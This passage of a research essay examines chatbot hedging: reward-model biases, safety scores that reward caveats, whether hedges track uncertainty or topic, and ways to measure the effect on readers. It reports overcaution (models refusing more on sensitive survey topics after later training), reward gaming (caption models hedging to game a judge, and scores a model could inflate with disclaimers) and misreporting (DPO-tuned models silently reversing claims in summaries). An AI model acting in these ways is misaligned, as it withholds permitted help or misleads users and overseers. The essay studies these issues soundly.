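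Newer reward models have a similar bias. *One Bias After Another* (2026) starts from a sensible ranking, in which a plain correct answer scores highest, followed by a hedged correct answer, a hedged wrong answer and a plain wrong answer. But all the reward models in the study scored plain wrong answers higher than hedged wrong ones. The researchers reduced this bias by adjusting the reward models, and the adjusted models' preference for hedges depended partly on their actual uncertainty.

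Bai and colleagues noticed an extreme case in 2022. On a test question about how American presidential elections work, their reward model scored a fluent answer with subtle errors much higher than "I'm sorry but I don't know the answer", which was honest but useless. But the same project had produced models that recommended therapy for minor complaints, so referring the user to a professional apparently raised the score, while admitting ignorance lowered it.

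### Doubt out, caution in?

General preference training could therefore remove epistemic hedges while safety training adds cautionary ones. A chatbot trained both ways might rarely write "I'm not sure this is right" and often write "consult a professional". This would be bad for readers, because cautionary hedges don't indicate whether the model is in doubt.

The evidence fits this idea but doesn't establish it. One of Zhou and colleagues' four datasets was Anthropic's, which covers both helpfulness and harmlessness, but their published figures combine all four, so we can't tell from them whether raters treated hedges differently when judging harm. Researchers could find out by separating the helpfulness comparisons from the harmlessness ones and counting "I'm not sure" and "consult a professional" separately in each. *BiasReducer* (2026), a study of how to correct reward models, allows for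 errors in both directions. It lists confidence and hedging as separate biases, each of which can affect scores regardless of an answer's quality.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared how people and reward models judged pairs of answers, and found that reward models favoured vague statements and jargon much more than people did. AI models used as judges also favoured vague answers more than people did. "Caution may be advisable" is vague but doesn't state that the model is unsure, so it could avoid the penalty for "I'm not sure".

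The findings on vagueness and jargon are also the closest available evidence that reward models favour impersonal wording. No published experiment seems to have compared reward scores for "you should see a doctor" and "a doctor should be consulted" with everything else the same. One example from Puri and Prakash's politeness data suggests the opposite preference. The answer they labelled more polite begins by thanking the user and saying "I can see how frustrating that must be", while the less polite one says "it would often be advisable to consult a healthcare provider". A developer who rewards warmth might get fewer impersonal sentences like the second, even if the total number of hedges rises.

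### When a hedge counts as safety

Sometimes the rules reward cautious wording more directly. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) includes instructions for an AI judge that decides whether an answer is harmful, partly by checking whether it gives "sensitive or consequential advice without modesty or care". That is a reasonable concern, but the easiest way for a chatbot to look modest is to add a hedge.

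One medical safety test gave answers points for hedging. In *Cross-Platform Evaluation of Large Language Model Safety in Pediatric Consultations*, Zolfaghari (2026) put 300 questions about children's health to three small or medium-sized open models. A program searched each answer for certain words and gave it a safety score from 0 to 15.

| What earned points | Maximum |
|---|---|
| No definite diagnosis | 3 |
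| A recommendation to see a doctor | 5 |
| Cautious phrases, one point each | 3 |
| Words that signal an emergency | 2 |
| No specific doses or treatment instructions | 2 |

The number of hedges correlated with the safety score (0.68), and Zolfaghari concludes that expressing uncertainty is a robust safety mechanism. But the score includes the hedges, so the two would be related even if hedging had no other benefit. The categories also overlap. "Should consult" counts as a cautious phrase and "consult" as a referral, so "you should consult a pediatrician" could earn six of the 15 points.

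The results show the circularity. The program gave no answer points for recognizing an emergency, which is odd because the word "immediately" should have earned them. The program may have failed to detect it. Without those points, an answer with no diagnosis, no dose and a referral scores 10, the median for all three models. An answer could score higher only by hedging. Answers with two or more hedges averaged 12.1, almost exactly the score expected from the scoring rules.

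Zolfaghari also reports that answers with two or more hedges never contained an inappropriate diagnosis, compared with 9% of the others. This would be better evidence because diagnosis is measured separately, but the reported averages imply that only about five answers had that many hedges. Comparing the models suggests that hedging didn't prevent inappropriate diagnoses. Mistral-7B hedged most, with 0.22 phrases per answer, and made such diagnoses in 13.0% of its answers. The two Llama models used 0.04 and 0.06 phrases per answer, and their rates were 7.7% and 6.0%.

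The models were instructed to use phrases such as "could be" and "possibly", so their hedging wasn't spontaneous either. The scoring rules give different examples, including "I am not a doctor", which may be why the program counted so few hedges.

Zolfaghari used the score to evaluate models, not to train them. But a model trained to maximize it could gain points by adding "I am not a doctor" to answers that were already safe. A better test would score only the substance, such as whether the answer would lead a parent to get help in time, and then check whether hedged answers scored higher.

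*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) trains models to describe images, using a judge that compares the claims in captions, and it needed a penalty to stop models from gaming the judge by hedging systematically. A model that writes "possibly a dog" presumably runs less risk of an error than one that writes "a dog". Each caption is allowed a number of free hedges, depending on its length, and every hedge beyond that cuts the reward by about 10%, so five extra hedges reduce it to 61% of its value. This discourages needless hedging, but the rule only counts hedges, so it also penalizes a model that has good reason to be unsure about many details.

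### What companies say they want

AI companies publish documents on how their models should behave, and at least one has said it wants fewer unnecessary caveats. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for Claude, and is part of Claude's training. However, Anthropic warns that Claude's outputs "might not always adhere to the constitution's ideals".

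OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls its formal framework for model behaviour. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz on the February 2025 version, lists "Express uncertainty" and "Provide information without giving regulated advice" among the rules. The first calls for epistemic hedges. The second could easily encourage cautionary ones, because "this is not medical advice" is a simple way to show that an answer is only information.

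OpenAI has also presented fewer caveats as an improvement to its product. In its March 2026 release notes, OpenAI wrote that a new ChatGPT model, GPT-5.3 Instant, "reduces unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing". The company apparently thought the previous model sounded both too cautious and too sure of itself, as one would expect if its hedges were in the wrong places. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI makes ChatGPT feel less ‘cringe’ with GPT-5.3 Instant update* (2026) reports that the change followed complaints that earlier versions sounded "stiff". For a later model, GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI promised answers that were "tighter and more to-the-point without losing substance".

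These statements describe the companies' aims. They don't show how often the models now hedge, or whether the remaining hedges reflect real doubt. "Caveat" could also mean several things, including disclaimers and referrals, which can change independently. A company could truthfully report fewer disclaimers while its chatbot sent users to a doctor as often as before.

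## Do models' hedges follow their uncertainty or the topic?

OpenAI has promised fewer caveats, but this helps users only if the caveats it removes didn't reflect real doubt. That depends on when a chatbot hedges. The *doubt hypothesis*, as I'll call it, is that a chatbot hedges more when it is more likely to be wrong, whatever the subject. The *topic hypothesis* is that it hedges more when the subject is sensitive, even if it is no more likely to be wrong. The invented figures below show what we would expect to see under each hypothesis.

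| Question | Chance of a right answer | Hedged, if hedges follow doubt | Hedged, if hedges follow topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine and well known ("What is the capital of France?") | 95% | 10% | 10% |
| Routine and obscure ("When did this minor painter die?") | 60% | 70% | 10% |
| Sensitive and well known ("Do vaccines cause autism?") | 95% | 10% | 70% |
| Sensitive and obscure ("Does this rare drug interact with this herb?") | 60% | 70% | 70% |

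If the four kinds of question are equally common, both chatbots hedge 40% of their answers, so their overall hedging rates can't tell them apart. Comparing easy trivia with obscure medical questions can't either, because the rate rises from 10% to 70% for both. A useful test has to compare hedging across subjects at equal accuracy, or between easy and hard questions on the same subject.

Models' hedges seem to reflect their uncertainty to some extent, but they also vary with the topic and the social setting.

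### Do tuned models use more passives?

The best comparison of models before and after tuning is evidence against the common assumption that AI models write in the passive voice. *“It is important to consult” a linguist* (Casal, Stewart and Windsor, 2025), a study of medical and financial advice, repeats that assumption in its review of earlier work.

Reinhart and colleagues, in *Do LLMs write like humans?* (2024), gave six models about the first 500 words of thousands of human texts, including news, fiction, blogs and academic articles, and compared the models' next 500 words with the human author's. Two were *base models*, trained only to predict text. The other four were *instruction-tuned*, which means developers had trained them further to follow instructions and answer questions. The table gives the human rate per 1,000 words and each model's rate as a percentage of it.

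| Feature | Human rate | Llama 3 70B, base | Llama 3 70B, tuned | GPT-4o, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentless passives | 7.8 | 98% | 89% | 53% |
| Passives with "by" | 0.9 | 103% | 107% | 63% |
| Abstract nouns such as "development" | 14.6 | 91% | 151% | 214% |
| Hedges such as "almost" | 1.3 | 92% | 67% | 63% |
| "Can", "may", "might" and "could" | 5.7 | 99% | 116% | 104% |
| "I", "we" and "our" | 35.3 | 127% | 108% | 62% |
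| "You" and "your" | 15.7 | 110% | 81% | 52% |

The tuned Llama model used slightly fewer agentless passives than its base version, and GPT-4o used about half as many as people do. OpenAI hasn't released a base version of GPT-4o, so the table can't show how much of that gap comes from tuning. But the table doesn't support the idea that tuning makes models write more passives.

Tuned models do become more impersonal in other ways. The tuned Llama used far more abstract nouns than the base version, and used "I" and "you" less often. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found a similar pattern in essays. Essays that people wrote with AI contained half as many pronouns as essays they wrote alone. When models revised human drafts, they cut pronouns by 31–56%, even when the researchers asked for minimal edits. "Consultation with a professional is advisable" is therefore probably more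 typical of a tuned model than "a professional should be consulted".

Users who notice a lot of passives in chatbot answers may be right, because the answers are long. In Casal and colleagues' data, GPT-4o's medical answers averaged 462 words and the human experts' answers averaged 92. At the rates in the table, that would be about 1.9 agentless passives per chatbot answer and 0.7 per human answer. These estimates are rough because the rates come from other kinds of text.

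The feature called "hedges" covers phrases that blur a claim, such as "something like" and "almost", while "may" and "might" are counted separately. Tuning made hedges less common and words like "may" and "might" more common. With both groups combined, the tuned Llama's use of these words was about 9% higher than the base version's. Even this total is a poor measure of doubt, because it includes "can", which also appears in plain statements of fact such as "ibuprofen can raise your blood pressure".

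*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) also found that a base model, Llama 3.1, came closest to human style overall. Neither study shows what safety training does, because instruction tuning is a different kind of training and released chatbots have usually had both. Reinhart and colleagues dropped every text that any of the models refused to continue or answered too briefly, so their data leave out some of the most cautious replies. Their study also included no requests for advice.

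### What does a model's "perhaps" mean?

To test the doubt hypothesis, researchers need a measure of a model's doubt that doesn't depend on its words. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, got one by asking a model the same question many times. Another AI model then checked whether the new answers contradicted each sentence of the original. The confidence of a sentence *s* is

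confidence(*s*) = 1 − (new answers that contradict *s*) ÷ (all new answers)

Liu and Cohan measured the confidence that goes with hedges such as "perhaps" in 13 models, using 11 sets of questions. If a model writes "perhaps the painter died in 1871" and 5 of 20 new answers give a different year, its confidence in that sentence is 75%. The model's confidence for "perhaps" is the average over every sentence in which it used the word.

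This test is lenient because it only requires a model to use "perhaps" consistently, not the way people do. A model that wrote "perhaps" whenever it was 90% confident would pass, and a reader could in principle learn that its "perhaps" means 90% confidence.

Models' hedges only partly follow their uncertainty. Within one set of questions, the phrase a model used was a fairly good guide to its confidence. GPT-5's confidence in a new sentence differed from its usual confidence when using the same phrase by an average of 11 percentage points. The average difference was 26 points when the new sentence came from a different set of questions. The same phrase also tended to reflect higher confidence on sets of questions where the model was more accurate, so "perhaps" could signal more confidence on an easy set than on a hard one.

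Liu and Cohan also checked whether each model ranked its phrases in the same order from one set of questions to the next. A correlation of 1 would mean the same order, and 0 would mean no relation. They calculated the correlation first with plain sentences counted as one of the "phrases", and then without them.

| Model | Including plain sentences | Hedging phrases only |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.88 | 0.27 |
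| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.46 | 0.18 |

For most of these models, the consistent part was largely whether they hedged at all. Whether they wrote "probably" or "possibly" was much less informative. This supports a weak form of the doubt hypothesis, in which a hedge gives users some indication of the model's uncertainty but the choice of hedge adds little.

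Larger models used their hedging phrases more consistently, but the phrases didn't separate levels of confidence any more clearly. When Liu and Cohan told four of the models that they had good access to their own uncertainty, the confidence levels behind different phrases moved closer together.

Liu and Cohan's test has some limits. It measures confidence by consistency, so a model that gives the same wrong answer 20 times counts as fully confident. They also told the models to hedge when uncertain, so the test shows whether models can hedge sensibly when asked, but not whether they normally do. The newest models in the study, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro, already have successors. Liu and Cohan didn't compare sensitive subjects with routine ones at equal confidence, so their results provide little evidence about whether hedges follow the topic.

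### The same question from a king

Hedging can also change even when the topic and question stay the same. Ulmer and colleagues asked six commercial models 250 trivia questions while varying whom the model was supposed to be talking to. The model's roles included an employee trying to impress the boss, a suspect under interrogation, and a citizen addressing a monarch.

In a neutral conversation, most models expressed their confidence either in words or in numbers, or not at all. In one with a strict hierarchy, they almost always expressed it, often in both ways. This includes statements of certainty such as "I am certain, Your Majesty", so it doesn't necessarily mean they hedged more. The link between wording and accuracy also changed, so that in some cases models used stronger phrases for right answers than for wrong ones, and in others they did the reverse. The questions were identical,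 so their difficulty can't explain the difference.

The models presumably learned from human text that people speak carefully to kings. The result also matters for ordinary chatbots, because a company can put its own instructions before every conversation. A chatbot told to play a deferential assistant might hedge differently from one told to play an expert, even if both run on the same model.

### Is there a cautious voice for sensitive subjects?

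*Demands Are All You Need* (2026) at first seems to support the topic hypothesis. Three small models answered 50 objective questions, such as who wrote *Hamlet*, and 50 subjective ones, such as whether governments should regulate social media. An AI judge scored the hedging in each answer from 0 (none) to 4 (excessive). With no added instructions, the answers averaged 0.07 on objective questions and 1.59 on subjective ones.

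But this compares the top row of the table of predictions with something like the bottom row. The objective questions were so easy that a model had no reason to be uncertain. The subjective questions have no agreed answer, and some of them, such as which programming language is best for beginners, aren't sensitive at all. A chatbot that hedged only when it was uncertain would produce much the same result.

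The experiment also found that the hedging score for subjective questions fell from 1.59 to 0.43 when the prompt ended with a demand for a straight answer and "no maybes". This demand presumably gave the models no new information about the questions, so much of the hedging depended on what the user seemed to want. Demanding a straight answer can also make the answer worse. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 declared that eating meat is unethical, as the prompt seemed to require, and then called its own answer misleading.

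Bardol (2025), in *ChatGPT Reads Your Tone and Responds Accordingly — Until It Doesn't*, makes the strongest claim that models use a special cautious voice on sensitive topics. Bardol wrote neutral, positive and negative versions of 52 questions and put them to GPT-4 in March 2025. For example, the neutral question "Is justice harsher for people from minorities?" had a positive version beginning "Isn't it obvious that…" and a negative one beginning "It's dubious to say that…". The paper reports that the user's tone affected answers on everyday subjects, but the model stayed "flatly neutral" on sensitive ones.

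The paper's own figures don't support this, because they show a large effect of tone on sensitive subjects. Negatively worded prompts got a negative answer 67% of the time, and positively worded prompts got a positive answer 40% of the time. Neither kind got an answer of the opposite tone. Some totals also disagree. The text counts 21 negative answers overall, but the percentages in the main table work out to about 13.

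The method is weak too. GPT-4 answered each prompt once and then rated its own answer, so one unusual reply could change the result. It rated whether the answer took an affirmative, negative or neutral position, not its tone or hedging. "The evidence on gun control is mixed" would count as neutral, and may also describe the evidence accurately. GPT-4 is also several generations old, so even if Bardol's conclusion about it were right, it wouldn't tell us much about current models.

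There is better evidence that *refusals* follow the topic. In *The Alignment Veto*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2025) asked 26 models survey questions about values in 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. Instruction-tuned models refused 23.9% of questions on sensitive subjects such as homosexuality and domestic violence, and 12.4% of harmless ones.

Models were also less accurate on the sensitive questions they did answer, so uncertainty could explain some of that difference. The researchers looked at the probabilities models gave to each possible answer when they refused. On average, these were closer to the real survey results than the answers the models gave to other sensitive questions (0.718 against 0.690, where 1 is a perfect match). If the refusals came from ignorance, the match should have been worse on the refused questions.

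The difference is small and rests on 29 sensitive questions. With a broader set of 222, the average advantage disappeared. The researchers think this is because models refuse mainly on the few subjects that safety training targets, rather than on sensitive subjects in general. That is plausible, but it means the finding may not extend to medical or legal advice. Refusing also differs from hedging, and a model could refuse to discuss one subject while speaking plainly about another.

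Some caution varies by subject in ways that neither doubt nor risk easily explains. GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example, often added disclaimers to answers about mental health but rarely to answers about drug interactions. Caution can also change over time. When Sharma and colleagues gave models medical images to interpret, the share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The subject alone can't explain this drop, because the images were still medical.

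A serious situation can make a model say less about uncertainty. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), a study of how models communicate risk, reports that Jackson and colleagues (2025) found models were less likely to explain a probability when the scenario was more severe or the user sounded anxious. A frightened patient might therefore receive sympathy instead of the odds that a calmer patient would get.

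### Guessing about facts

On ordinary factual questions, models usually express too little doubt. In March 2025, the *Columbia Journalism Review* gave chatbots extracts from news articles and asked for details such as the headline and publisher. Ulmer and colleagues report that ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time, hedged 7.5% of its answers and never declined to answer. Even if all those hedges were on wrong answers, about 89% of its wrong answers would have had no hedge.

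Newer models still differ widely in how often they guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge on which a model can decline to answer. The test's "hallucination rate" is the share of questions a model guessed on, rather than declining, among those it failed to answer correctly. Artificial Analysis reported rates of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*, November 2026), and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*, October 2026).

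The hallucination rate here is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, not among all its answers. Suppose two models each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly. The first has a hallucination rate of 59%, so it answers about 24 of the other 40 wrongly and declines the rest, and 72% of its answers are right. The second has a rate of 4%, so it gives fewer than two wrong answers, and 97% of its answers are right. A user would have good reason to check the first model's answers and little reason to check the second's, even though both answer the same number of questions correctly.

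A low rate doesn't prove good judgment, because a model that declined every question would score 0%. The rate means little without the share of questions the model answers correctly. It also doesn't measure how a guess was worded. "It may have been 1871, but I'm not sure" and "It was 1871" both count as guesses if the year is wrong, even though the second would leave a reader much more confident in the date.

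Still, the gap between 59% and 4% is more likely due to differences in how developers trained these models to handle ignorance than to a basic inability of language models to recognize what they don't know.

### Too much and too little in the same model

People complain that chatbots hedge everything and also that they bluff, and both complaints can be true of the same model, such as the topic-driven chatbot in the table of predictions. Out of 100 sensitive questions with well-known answers, it hedges on 70, although it gets only 5 wrong. Out of 100 obscure questions on routine subjects, it gets 40 wrong but hedges on only 10. If those 10 hedges fall at random, about 36 of the 40 wrong answers will have no hedge.

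A model could easily learn to hedge based on topic rather than uncertainty, because a sensitive subject is easier to recognize than a gap in its own knowledge. A question about vaccines usually contains the word "vaccine", but nothing in "When did this minor painter die?" shows that the model is likely to be wrong, so it has to judge how well it knows the answer. Training that rewards caution about harm and penalizes "I'm not sure" would also encourage hedging by topic.

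Changing the total amount of hedging is therefore a bad remedy. Fewer hedges everywhere would make the answer about vaccines clearer but the answer about the painter more misleading, and more hedges everywhere would do the opposite. Developers need to remove hedges from answers like the one about vaccines and add them to answers like the one about the painter. A single hedging rate for the whole model won't show whether that has happened.

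Users can also wrongly apply what they learn from one subject to another. Someone who mostly asks about health, and sees the chatbot hedge those answers, may assume it would also tell them if it didn't know when a painter died.

### Does any study isolate safety training?

None of the evidence so far shows that safety training causes models to hedge according to the topic rather than their uncertainty. To show that, researchers would have to change the safety training and keep everything else the same.

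Comparing a model at successive stages of training can partly show whether its hedges follow its uncertainty or the topic. Developers often begin with *supervised fine-tuning*, in which the model imitates example answers. Many then use *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers. In *The Alignment Veto*, a version of the open model OLMo refused 9.3% of sensitive questions after supervised fine-tuning, 18.6% after DPO, and 35.7% after a last stage of reinforcement learning. The answers it did give became slightly more accurate over the three stages, so the extra refusals don't seem to come from lost knowledge.

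The comparison shows that something in the later training made the model refuse more, but it doesn't show whether safety training was the cause. Each stage mixes many kinds of data, and refusals rose most in the last one, which rewards answers that a program can check.

Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, come closest to isolating the effect of safety training. They asked models to summarize documents that attributed a claim to an apparently reputable study. Each document had two versions, one with a claim the model would accept and one with a claim it would reject. A faithful summary reports the claim either way. The table shows how the open model Tulu-3 70B handled documents on safety-related subjects such as health misinformation and social bias.

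| Summary | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 90.9% | 36.3% |
| Weakened the claim with a hedge ("the study alleges") | 2.3% | 4.9% |
| Reversed the claim without saying so | 6.2% | 46.9% |

After DPO, the model hedged twice as often, but still rarely. It changed much more in another way, by starting to report the opposite of what the document said. The researchers write that DPO "trains away the hedges and disclaimers" that would have made this change visible. That doesn't quite fit their figures for this model, where hedges became slightly more common, but they are right that hedging was not the main effect. Anyone who measured only hedges would have concluded that DPO hardly changed the model.

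Other models were cautious in ways that readers could at least see. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to summarize 46.6% of the documents, and Gemma 3 27B added a disclaimer to 24.4%.

The researchers also trained a model without the safety data. Its *faithfulness gap*, or how much more often it faithfully reports claims it accepts than claims it rejects, was still 8.7 percentage points after supervised fine-tuning, and DPO added another 11.5. So a gap of about 20 points can appear without any safety data. Perhaps ordinary preference data teaches a model to favour true statements over false ones, and the model wrongly applies this preference to summaries.

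This is the right kind of experiment, but it measures whether summaries are faithful. A hedge that misreports someone else's claim in a summary is different from one that weakens the model's own claim in an answer about ibuprofen. No published study seems to have trained the same model with and without safety data and then counted the hedges in its advice.

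## How can a change in communicated content be detected?

A short program can quickly count the hedges in a model's advice before and after safety training. Finding out whether readers understand the advice differently is harder, because researchers have to show people the answers and ask what they understood.

### What a word count catches

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) includes a typical word list. Four models judged who was at fault in 2,939 personal disputes from a Reddit forum. To measure how confident their explanations sounded, a program searched them for hedges and for *boosters*, words that make a claim sound more certain.

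| Type | Words |
|---|---|
| Hedges | seem, appear, might, could, may, perhaps, possibly, maybe, probably, likely, unclear, uncertain |
| Boosters | clearly, obviously, definitely, certainly, undoubtedly, unquestionably, absolutely |

The score is

net stance = (boosters − hedges) ÷ words × 100

To prevent some mistakes, the program ignores a listed word if "not", "no", "n't", "never", "neither" or "nor" appears among the three words before it, so "not clearly" doesn't count as a booster.

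The researchers also read 200 uses of "reasonable", "understandable" and "valid", which can look like hedges, and found that none was one. About two thirds were plain verdicts, such as "Your reaction is reasonable". They warn that a word list built for moral disputes may not suit other subjects.

On this list, the plain ibuprofen answer from the start scores 0. The cautious one scores −4.3 because it has one hedge ("may") in 23 words. Changing "Caution may be advisable" to "Caution is advisable" would raise its score to 0, but the user still wouldn't know whether to take the tablet tonight.

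Some invented sentences show other ways the count can go wrong.

| Sentence | Hedges counted | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm not entirely sure about this." | 0 | None of these words is on the list |
| "Ibuprofen does not seem safe here." | 0 | "Not" cancels "seem", but the sentence is still tentative |
| "You could take paracetamol instead." | 1 | "Could" introduces a suggestion |
| "The advice changed in May." | 1 | "May" is a month |

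A better program could fix all four. It still couldn't tell whether a particular reader takes "may" as doubt, tact or self-protection.

### An automated audit

Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind used hedge counts on a larger scale in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, which studies AI agents that search for patterns in another model's behaviour. In one test, an agent running on Gemini 3.5 Flash looked for contested subjects on which GPT-4o mini's answers sounded overconfident. The agent proposed a subject and wrote questions about it, such as "Do seed oils cause systemic inflammation?" A program checked whether each of GPT-4o mini's answers contained a hedge, and the agent tested whether more than 33% of the answers on a subject had none.

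An agent that tests many subjects will find some patterns by chance. If it tested 100 subjects with no unusual patterns, the usual 5% threshold would still flag about five. The researchers' method keeps the expected share of false discoveries below a chosen limit, here 10%. It reported about 12 patterns per run, and nearly all of them held up on 100 fresh questions. Asking GPT-4o mini to describe its own behaviour produced 7.5 patterns per run, and on average fewer than one held up. A developer therefore shouldn't rely on a model's own account of when it hedges.

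The confirmed patterns are only patterns in hedge words, and the researchers didn't ask any readers how sure the answers sounded. The 33% baseline is the researchers' assumption about how a well-calibrated model would behave. A single hedge also makes the whole answer count as hedged, so longer answers are more likely to count. If each sentence has a 5% chance of containing a hedge, an answer of five sentences has a 23% chance of containing at least one, and an answer of 20 sentences has a 64% chance. A model that started writing longer answers would look more cautious even if its individual sentences hadn't changed.

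### Changing the wording and nothing else

A reader experiment starts with one answer and changes only the wording. Hedging and impersonal register can vary separately, which gives four versions of the same advice:

| | Addresses the reader | Impersonal |
|---|---|---|
| No hedge | You should avoid ibuprofen with this pill. | Ibuprofen should be avoided with this pill. |
| Hedge | You should probably avoid ibuprofen with this pill. | Ibuprofen should probably be avoided with this pill. |

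Comparing the rows shows the effect of "probably", and comparing the columns shows the effect of leaving out "you". Comparing the original two ibuprofen answers couldn't separate these effects, because the cautious one was both hedged and impersonal.

Researchers then have to check that the facts are the same in every version. This is easy for a single sentence but harder for a full answer, especially if a language model did the rewriting. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite their disputes, and two people checked 100 of the results. Both found that all 100 kept the core conflict, but they agreed much less about whether anything else had changed by accident. One reported unintended changes in 19 texts and the other in eight, and their figures imply that they both picked the same text only once. So confirming that a rewrite keeps the main point is much easier than confirming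 that it changes nothing else.

A stricter check would give each version to different readers and ask them to list the drug, the danger and the conditions under which the advice applies. If the lists differ, the rewrite has changed the facts. Numbers need particular care, because adding "about" to one changes the claim.

Next, the researchers assign readers to versions at random. Each reader should see only one version, since anyone who sees two will notice the word "probably" and may guess what the experiment is about. The questions should cover the different parts of communicated content separately:

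| What to measure | Question |
|---|---|
| The claim | How likely is ibuprofen to make this pill work less well, from 0 to 100? |
| The speaker's confidence | How sure is the chatbot of that, from 0 to 100? |
| The recommendation | What does the chatbot think you should do tonight? |
| Responsibility | If you follow the answer and fall ill, how responsible are you, the chatbot and the company? |

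A reader could think the chatbot is very unsure and still think the danger is high, for example because they already knew about it. Asking only about trust would miss this. The recommendation question works best open-ended, because a list of choices would suggest answers the reader hadn't thought of.

People don't always do what they say they would, so an experiment should include a real choice where possible. Moreno-Medina and colleagues measured donations to police reform as well as opinions, and found that vaguer wording modestly reduced donations. Researchers shouldn't test real drug interactions this way, but they could offer readers a small payment for a correct answer and let them spend part of it on checking a reliable source. If fewer readers pay to check after the hedged version than after the unhedged one, the hedge isn't working as a warning.

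### How many readers?

People differ a lot in how they use a 100-point scale, which makes small effects hard to see. For two versions, the number of readers needed for each is

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² ÷ *d*²

Here *d* is the smallest difference worth finding, and SD is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual ratings spread around their average. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance threshold, and the 0.84 to 80% *power*, meaning that if the difference is real, four out of five such experiments will detect it.

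Detecting a 5-point difference when the standard deviation is 25 points takes 392 readers per version (2 × 7.84 × 625 ÷ 25), or 784 in total.

| Difference to detect | Readers per version |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 98 |
| 5 points | 392 |
| 2 points | 2,450 |

With all four versions of the ibuprofen sentence, 784 readers are still enough to detect a 5-point effect of "probably" and a 5-point effect of impersonal wording, because every reader counts towards both comparisons. Detecting a 5-point difference between the effect of "probably" in impersonal sentences and its effect in personal ones takes 784 readers for each version, or 3,136 altogether. Many experiments on AI answers have been much smaller, so two kinds of hedge may differ even where these experiments found no difference.

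Adding readers doesn't make up for testing too few answers. An experiment with 3,136 people and a single question about ibuprofen shows only how people read answers to that question. To draw conclusions about medical advice in general, researchers need dozens of questions, each answered in every wording being compared, and an analysis that allows the effect of wording to vary between questions.

### Asking people to pass it on

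Readers can infer from a rating scale what the researchers care about. *Free retelling* avoids this because people describe the answer in their own words. After reading an answer about ibuprofen, for example, they might write a message to a relative who takes the same pill. One person might write "don't take ibuprofen", another "it said to ask someone", and a third "it didn't really know".

Two coders who don't know which version each person read then record whether the message contains an instruction, how firm it is, who is supposed to act, and whether anyone has doubts. They should also record what the doubt is about, because "doctors aren't sure" and "the chatbot wasn't sure" are different conclusions that counting hedges can't distinguish.

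A study that asks readers to retell a text needs about as many readers as one that asks them to rate it. If 50% of the retellings of one version contain a firm instruction and 60% of the retellings of another do, an experiment needs about 385 readers per version to detect the difference with 80% power.

The main problem with retellings is that people may copy the original phrasing, as in the retellings of the police killing. A short unrelated task before the retelling would make the wording harder to remember. Asking participants to write the retelling as a message to a ten-year-old would also help, since few people would use a phrase like "caution may be advisable" with a child.

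Researchers can also pass a message along a chain of readers, each retelling it in writing to the next, and check whether "probably" is still there after the second or third retelling. If it is lost, a tentative warning could become a firm rule.

### Comparing a model before and after

None of this shows that safety training caused the wording. To test this, researchers can compare *checkpoints*, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training. They ask the same questions of the checkpoints from just before and just after safety training. Half the questions are on sensitive subjects and half are on neutral ones, and the model should be equally accurate on both.

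A rise in hedging on the sensitive questions isn't enough, because the same stage of training may make the model hedge more about everything. A *difference-in-differences* subtracts that general change. If H is the share of answers that contain a hedge, then

effect = (H sensitive, after − H sensitive, before) − (H neutral, after − H neutral, before)

In an invented example, the model answers 80% of both kinds of question correctly at both checkpoints:

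| Hedged answers | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive questions | 20% | 50% | +30 points |
| Neutral questions | 15% | 25% | +10 points |

The effect is 30 − 10 = 20 points. If the answers are independent, 500 questions of each kind give a 95% confidence interval of about 12 to 28 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

This calculation assumes that without safety training, hedging would have risen by the same number of points on both kinds of question, which may not hold. Suppose some other part of the training doubles all hedging, from 5% to 10% on neutral questions and from 20% to 40% on sensitive ones. The formula then gives a safety training effect of 15 points, even though hedging doubled on both kinds of question for another reason. The best check is to repeat the training stage without the safety data and see whether the gap still appears. Zahraei and colleagues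 trained a model without safety data when they studied summaries, but academic researchers can only do this with open models whose training data is public.

Matching question sets by accuracy is also imperfect, because a model could get 80% of each set right in different ways. Its confidence might be 80% for every answer in one set, but near 100% for four fifths of the answers in the other and low for the rest. If its hedging tracks its confidence, it would hedge very differently on the two sets. Researchers can reduce this problem by asking each question many times, as Liu and Cohan did, and matching questions by how consistent the answers are.

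Refusals should also be counted separately. If safety training makes a model refuse the questions it is least sure about, its remaining answers may contain fewer hedges, and the model could seem less cautious even though it has become more so.

The formula works for reader ratings as well as hedge counts, but two checkpoints will rarely write answers that differ only in wording. The later one might leave out a dose or add a side effect. A mixed version, with the facts of the earlier answer in the style of the later one, can separate the effect of wording from the effect of facts. Suppose readers rate the danger of ibuprofen at 62 out of 100 after the earlier answer, 51 after the mixed version and 47 after the later answer. Of the 15-point drop, 11 points come from the wording and 4 from the facts.

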